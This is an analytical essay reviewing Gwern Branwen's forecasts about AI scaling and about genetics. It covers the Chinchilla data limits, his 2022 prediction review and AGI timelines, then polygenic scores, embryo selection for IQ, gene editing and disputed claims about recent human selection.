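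### Objections to scaling

Some people doubted that GPT-3 was much of a leap. A contributor to the online discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* looked at scores on the Penn Treebank, an old language test, and judged that ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's level in another year or two. That may well be right about the scores, but Gwern had already remarked that nothing in the standard benchmarks would lead anyone to expect what the model could do. A believer in scaling would also expect greater spending to produce a result two years early.

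The limited supply of text is a more serious problem. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The research notes *The scaling hypothesis: evidence for and against* explain that, by this measure, GPT-3 had been trained on far too little text for its size. DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 20 per parameter. At that ratio GPT-3 would have needed 3.5 trillion tokens, but it was trained on 300 billion. Larger models would therefore run short of good text sooner than the 2020 formulas implied.

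The essay *Will scaling work* describes a way around the shortage. Suppose a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts at writing a change to a program. Its developers train it on the successes until it succeeds ten times in a hundred, then ninety, and then they move on to longer programs. The model doesn't have to judge its work perfectly, as long as it judges better than it writes. This method has worked best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to a history essay, where no program can check which draft is right.

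Another objection is that much of the progress came from better methods. Branwen's own essay cites an estimate that better hardware and algorithms together halve the cost of a given level of performance every 16 months. Chinchilla improved on earlier models through a more sensible division of computing power between size and data. In the interview, Branwen replies that researchers mostly find good algorithms by trial and error, which takes computing power, so "compute comes first". He mentions a 1988 forerunner of the residual network that worked, but on too small a scale for anyone to care. This is a good account of where algorithms come from, but algorithms still matter. If two laboratories have the same chips, the one with better methods will build the better model.

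The heavy use of reinforcement learning since 2024 weakens the 2020 version of the argument most. Developers now train models to reason by rewarding correct answers and let them compute for longer before replying. Progress did not level off by the end of 2025, although a commenter on Redwood Research's blog had argued that it probably would, because the gains from larger text-trained models had run out and these newer techniques were reaching their own limits. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

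Reinforcement learning has thus become much more than a minor addition, but it also improves with computing power, and it works on top of a network that has already learned from text. In 2020, Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race toward large models of text, images and video that would serve as the backbone of agents trained by reinforcement on thousands of tasks, "such as coding". In October 2025 he added his answer, "Roughly, yes." The claim that simple methods improve with more computation has held up, though predicting text on a larger scale has not been enough by itself.

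### The 2022 review and his later notes

One forecast from 2020 failed quickly. Gwern had thought it unlikely that many organizations would change their approach because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". In May 2022, he listed large models from Google, DeepMind and Facebook in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. That review also made predictions for the next two years. The page now links to an outside evaluation from October 2024, and Gwern has added his own verdicts in brackets, some dated 2025.

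He called video "the next modality that will fall" and expected whoever succeeded to keep the model private. OpenAI showed minute-long clips from Sora in February 2024 and did not release the model's parameters. He also predicted that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest "dense" Transformer, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. Going by published parameter counts, he was right, as Meta's largest dense model of 2024 had 405 billion.

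Total parameter counts kept rising in "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network at a time. In these models, a router sends each token to a few sub-networks. Gwern had doubted that this was the right design, and he wrote in a later note that it was not, because newer versions use many small experts. He gives himself too much credit, because DeepSeek-V3, a prominent Chinese model from late 2024, still has a router that picks 8 of 256 experts for each token.

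Gwern predicted that the big companies would be "too terrified of PR" to give the public direct access to their models. Six months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google and others rushed out competitors. Gwern calls this his "most important wrong prediction" but doesn't feel bad about it, since he thinks nobody can predict such a "Sputnik moment". That excuses him for not foreseeing ChatGPT's popularity, but it is a weaker excuse for his confidence that the companies would hold back, because in 2020 he had asked whether any organization would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment.

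Several other predictions remain open. He expected the largest vision models to stop being fooled by adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes. In his 2025 note, he writes that this is "not yet proven" and that researchers have abandoned the question. He expected models to learn continually once developers trained them on a constant stream of new data, and notes that research supports this but nobody uses it in practice. He has added no verdict to his description of China as "overrated probably", although the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now come from there. One of his more tentative guesses, that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden advance, did better. He listed it under "Wildcards" three years before AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

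### His timelines, then and later

In the 2024 interview, Branwen recalls that in the late 2000s he expected AGI well after 2050. After AlexNet the date "just kept dropping", by about two years every year, and he now considers 2028 a good starting point for personal planning. These figures are consistent, since a forecast of 2052 made in 2012 and moved two years earlier each year would reach 2028 in 2024.

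None of the overviews gives a date for AGI, so they can't confirm this. They also show no sign of the doubts he describes. He says he sometimes felt he had "overshot", first when people got carried away by AlphaGo and again after OpenAI's Dota project, when reinforcement learning failed to solve hard problems outside games. But in *2016 News* he treats AlphaGo's rise as a sign of how fast AI could advance, and in *2017 News* he asks what would happen if every year brought as much progress in reinforcement learning. In *2018 News* he calls the Dota system "an amazing achievement". A year later, when the disappointment should have been recent, he cited AlphaStar and MuZero as proof that scaling worked.

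He may have kept his doubts to himself, or he may have remembered them as stronger than they were after GPT-3 settled the question for him. The doubt he recorded in 2020 was about language models. He had expected the gains from increasing their size to shrink before the models reached 100 billion parameters.

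## Genetics: the forecasts and their record

In *2015 News*, Gwern described both genetics and AI as being in an "abrupt surge". His genetics forecasts are easier to check than his AI forecasts, because geneticists report much of their progress as a single percentage. The record stops with the 2019 overview.

### From a genome-wide study to a score

At millions of places in the genome, people commonly differ by one chemical letter. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers count how many copies of one version each person carries at each place (0, 1 or 2). They then estimate how much the trait changes with each extra copy. The effects are tiny, so researchers add them up into a polygenic score:

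score = Σ βⱼ xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the number of copies of the variant a person has at place j, and βⱼ is the estimated effect of one copy. Two copies of a variant worth +0.1 IQ points and one copy of a variant worth −0.05 add 0.15 points in total, and the full sum covers thousands of places. Researchers then test the score on people outside the original study and report how much of the variance it explains, which is the square of its correlation with the trait. A score that explains 11 percent of the variance has a correlation of 0.33.

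Larger studies make better scores. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, give the approximate rule

r² = h² / (1 + M / (N h²))

where r² is the variance explained, N is the number of people in the study, M is the effective number of variants, and h² is the most that those variants could ever explain. At first r² grows almost in proportion to N, and later it levels off near h². For years of schooling, enlarging the study from about 300,000 people to 1.1 million raised the variance explained from 3.2 to 11 percent.

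### The 10 percent forecast

Gwern's pages report these figures for each year's best scores. The education column refers to school achievement, which is easier to predict from these scores than years of schooling is.

| Annual page | Intelligence | Education | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2016 News* | 3.5% | 9% | no figure |
| *2017 News* | about 7%, then about 10% | no figure | about 40% |
| *2018 News* | 11% | 16% | no figure |

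In *2017 News* he singled out two improvements in method. One pools GWAS results for traits that share genes, so a huge study of education can improve the results of a smaller one of intelligence. The other, the lasso, which produced the 40 percent figure for height, fits many variants together and drops those that add little. He forecast that applying both to the coming datasets would push scores for intelligence above 10 percent, "and possibly much more". In *2018 News* he reported 11 percent and added "as I predicted last year".

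He was right, but he was predicting very little change if scores had already reached 10 percent. The 10 percent figure comes from a paper dated 2018, so he may have added it after making the forecast. In that case the forecast was bolder, because it started from 7 percent. The larger gain he thought possible did not occur during the years the pages cover. The 11 percent was also a best case. A score built from intelligence data alone explained 4.3 percent when Karavani and colleagues tested it on young Greek men.

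### Choosing among ten embryos

Embryo selection means choosing among embryos from in vitro fertilization (IVF) by genetic test. The expected gain from an 11 percent score takes three steps to work out:

1. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the score has one of 15 × √0.11, or about 5.0 points, across the population.
2. Score variance among siblings is about half that of the population. Dividing 5.0 by √2 gives a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.
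3. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 1.54 by 3.5 gives about 5.4 points.

A couple who picked the top-scoring embryo of ten would therefore expect a child about 5.4 points above the average of the ten. This estimate doesn't account for the score predicting differences in intelligence less well between siblings than between strangers.

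Selzam, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, tested this on British fraternal twins, including 1,569 pairs with intelligence scores. They compared how well differences in polygenic scores predicted differences in intelligence between twins in the same family and between families. Prediction was 48 percent weaker within families. For height, it was only 12 percent weaker, and that difference could have been due to chance.

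The likely reason is that parents provide a home as well as genes. Parents with variants linked to long schooling tend to have more education and better jobs, so the effects that a GWAS of unrelated people estimates for those variants include some of the benefit of growing up in such a home. Two embryos from one couple would grow up in the same home, so that part of the score doesn't help predict how they would differ. When Selzam and colleagues accounted for families' socioeconomic status, the gap for intelligence shrank to about a third of its original size.

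Taking 48 percent off the 5.4 points leaves 2.8. This is slightly too large a correction, because a score's accuracy among strangers falls between the two figures Selzam and colleagues compared. About 3 points is a fair estimate. Education scores may lose even more. In *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction*, the correlation between differences in score and differences in schooling is 0.256 for unrelated pairs but 0.089 for siblings.

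Gwern noticed the problem early, remarking in a note on a 2017 link that much of the benefit of embryo selection would be delayed by a generation, until the selected children became parents. His 2019 links include the Selzam paper, but he doesn't discuss it in that year's overview.

### The *Cell* paper

He does discuss the *Cell* paper by Karavani and colleagues in *2019 News*. He mocks it for concluding that "the glass was half-empty" and congratulates human geneticists on reinventing the breeder's equation, which animal breeders have long used to predict the gain from selection. The three steps above are a version of that equation.

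Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points from five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, and about 3 points from ten. They got these figures by simulating children from combinations of real people's genomes, and compared the results with a formula. Putting their 4.3 percent score and five embryos into the three steps gives 2.6 points, so Gwern did not dispute the arithmetic. His own 2016 estimate, using a 3.5 percent score, was also about 3 points from ten embryos. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, he lowered it to between 0.39 and 0.68 points after allowing for abnormal embryos, failed implantations and miscarriages, which made it lower than the estimate he was mocking.

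Unlike the equation, the paper also includes a check against grown children. In 28 large families, the child with the highest height score was the tallest in only seven and was shorter than the siblings' average in five. For intelligence, the paper works through a generous case with ten embryos, a score explaining 15 percent of the variance, and full use of the information from the parents' own IQs. The chosen child's expected IQ was 106, with a 95 percent range of 88 to 125.

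Gwern also joked that geneticists might soon rediscover a 1943 paper by the breeders Hazel and Lush on selecting for several traits at once. Karavani and colleagues had in fact included a formula for this. Selecting on T unrelated traits of equal weight divides the gain in each by √T. They present this as a limitation, but Gwern counts the total gain across all traits, which grows by a factor of √T. With four traits, each gain is half as large but the total is twice as large. Parents have reason to count his way if they care about general health rather than one particular trait.

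He was also wrong to suggest that the authors meant to reassure people. In Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, they expect the gain for IQ to increase substantially and see an "urgent need" for public debate and regulation.

### Embryo screening as a business

The embryo selection business has grown much as Gwern expected. In 2021, Genomic Prediction, a company he linked to in 2017, announced the first baby chosen by polygenic scores. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 survey whose author discloses conflicts of interest, the company charged $3,250 to test five embryos and tested only for disease. Two newer firms, Nucleus and Herasight, began offering IQ predictions in the summer of 2025. Herasight advertised a gain of about six IQ points from choosing among five embryos.

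Nucleus released a new model in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports the company's finding that the model explained about 19 percent of cognitive variation among siblings, and its projection that the best of ten embryos would score 7.2 points above the average. The three steps give nearly the same number. If the 19 percent holds up, Gwern's "possibly much more" has come true, several years late. However, the company tested the model on adult siblings of European ancestry, and nobody has yet tracked how children chosen this way turn out.

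That same month, the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. It recommended that the company change or drop several claims, and Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had advised against offering polygenic screening as a clinical service. These are recommendations. The United States had no law against such selection when Karavani and colleagues reviewed the rules in 2019. Much of Europe then allowed embryo testing only for serious medical risks, and China and Israel did not permit selection for traits.

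Embryo selection also faces ethical objections. Birney (2019), in *Why embryo selection for polygenic traits is wrong*, argues that a single laboratory should not make such a decision without broad support from society. Others fear a return of eugenics, whose early advocates led some governments to sterilize people by force. Another fear is that the rich will gain an inherited advantage. The Astral Codex Ten survey's response is that wealthy parents already buy tutors and health care and that sequencing keeps getting cheaper, though it acknowledges that IVF costs about $15,000 in the United States and has hardly become cheaper in 25 years. Polygenic scores also work best for people of European descent, because most of the data come from them.

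Karavani and colleagues warn that selecting for IQ would also raise the risk of autism and anorexia, because variants linked to higher intelligence are, on average, linked to those conditions too. Gwern argued in 2017 that autism is not a single condition, so parents could select for intelligence without selecting for autism. A score that weighs both intelligence and autism could reduce the problem, but a couple who looked only at predicted IQ would still run the risk.

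### Genome synthesis, laboratory eggs and gene editing

In *2016 News* Gwern was "astonished" that a complete human genome could be synthesized for about $1 billion. He thought this would make embryo selection and gene editing obsolete, because a laboratory could write any sequence. By 2019 researchers had built the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, which has four million letters, compared with about three billion in a human genome. In June 2025 the charity Wellcome committed £10 million to a project to develop the necessary tools, and building a single synthetic human chromosome was still a goal. Gwern allowed more than 15 years for a whole genome in his table, so his timetable has not been proved wrong, but embryo selection is far from obsolete.

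In 2018 he called growing eggs from stem cells the "key enabling technology", because a couple could then choose among hundreds or thousands of embryos. He expected gains of several standard deviations, but for intelligence alone, with an 11 percent score, the best of 1,000 embryos would gain only about 11 points, less than one standard deviation. Larger gains would require much better scores, many traits counted together, or iterated embryo selection, in which a laboratory repeatedly turns cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm. Gwern considers that last method one of the "scariest possibilities". In September 2025 a team in Oregon reported making human eggs with DNA from skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes, and each egg required a donor egg, so the method doesn't yet relieve the shortage of eggs.

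Gene editing produced the biggest surprise of those years. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Gwern found the backlash more striking than the births and accused He's critics of hypocrisy. Gwern was "cautiously optimistic" that the affair would lead to more careful work and not set the field back for decades. So far the backlash has mattered more. In May 2025 three organizations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on editing embryos for reproduction, although some startups have since raised money to study it. Gene editing in patients, whose children do not inherit the changes, has done far better. American and British regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease in late 2023.

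### Disputed claims about recent selection

Gwern's least secure genetic claims are about evolution. In 2017 he announced the "resolution" of a long argument over whether people with genes for higher intelligence were having fewer children. He concluded that they were, to a meaningful degree, in Iceland, the United States and Britain. He also wrote that selection had slowly worked against intelligence for tens of thousands of years and then reversed fairly recently.

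Two 2019 papers in *eLife*, by Jeremy Berg and colleagues and by Mashaal Sohail and colleagues, showed how such findings can go wrong. Earlier research had found strong evidence that selection made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. Most of that evidence disappeared when the two teams used effect estimates from the UK Biobank, whose participants have more similar ancestry. If northerners are taller partly because of diet and also happen to carry a variant that doesn't affect height more often than southerners do, a GWAS that doesn't fully separate the groups will show the variant adding a little height. The error is negligible for one variant, but over thousands of variants it can look like selection.

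Both teams studied height, so they did not directly refute Gwern's claims about intelligence. But the twin results show that education and intelligence depend more than height on family circumstances, so studies of them are more prone to this kind of error. His account of ancient selection is the most vulnerable to it, because it compares people from very different populations and periods. When a study he linked in 2017 found no sign of selection in Europeans, he suggested that earlier and later selection might have canceled out. That is possible, but it would let almost any result fit his account.

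The claim about recent generations has better support because the evidence compares people born a few decades apart in the same country. But the effect is small. In the Icelandic study he links, the average education score fell by roughly a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade, while actual schooling rose. The education score also doesn't measure intelligence directly.

### Genetics and AI compared in 2022

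In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern wrote that when he reread old papers, a deep learning paper from 2015 struck him as "a Stone Age paper", while a genetics paper usually looked as though it could have appeared that day. He gives no year for the genetics paper, but the comparison implies one of about the same age. He also called the 2010s a golden era for genetics, so he did not mean the comparison as an insult. The comparison fits the later history of his forecasts. Companies in 2026 still rank embryos with polygenic scores, the tool he was following in 2016, and the techniques he expected to replace it have not reached the clinic.
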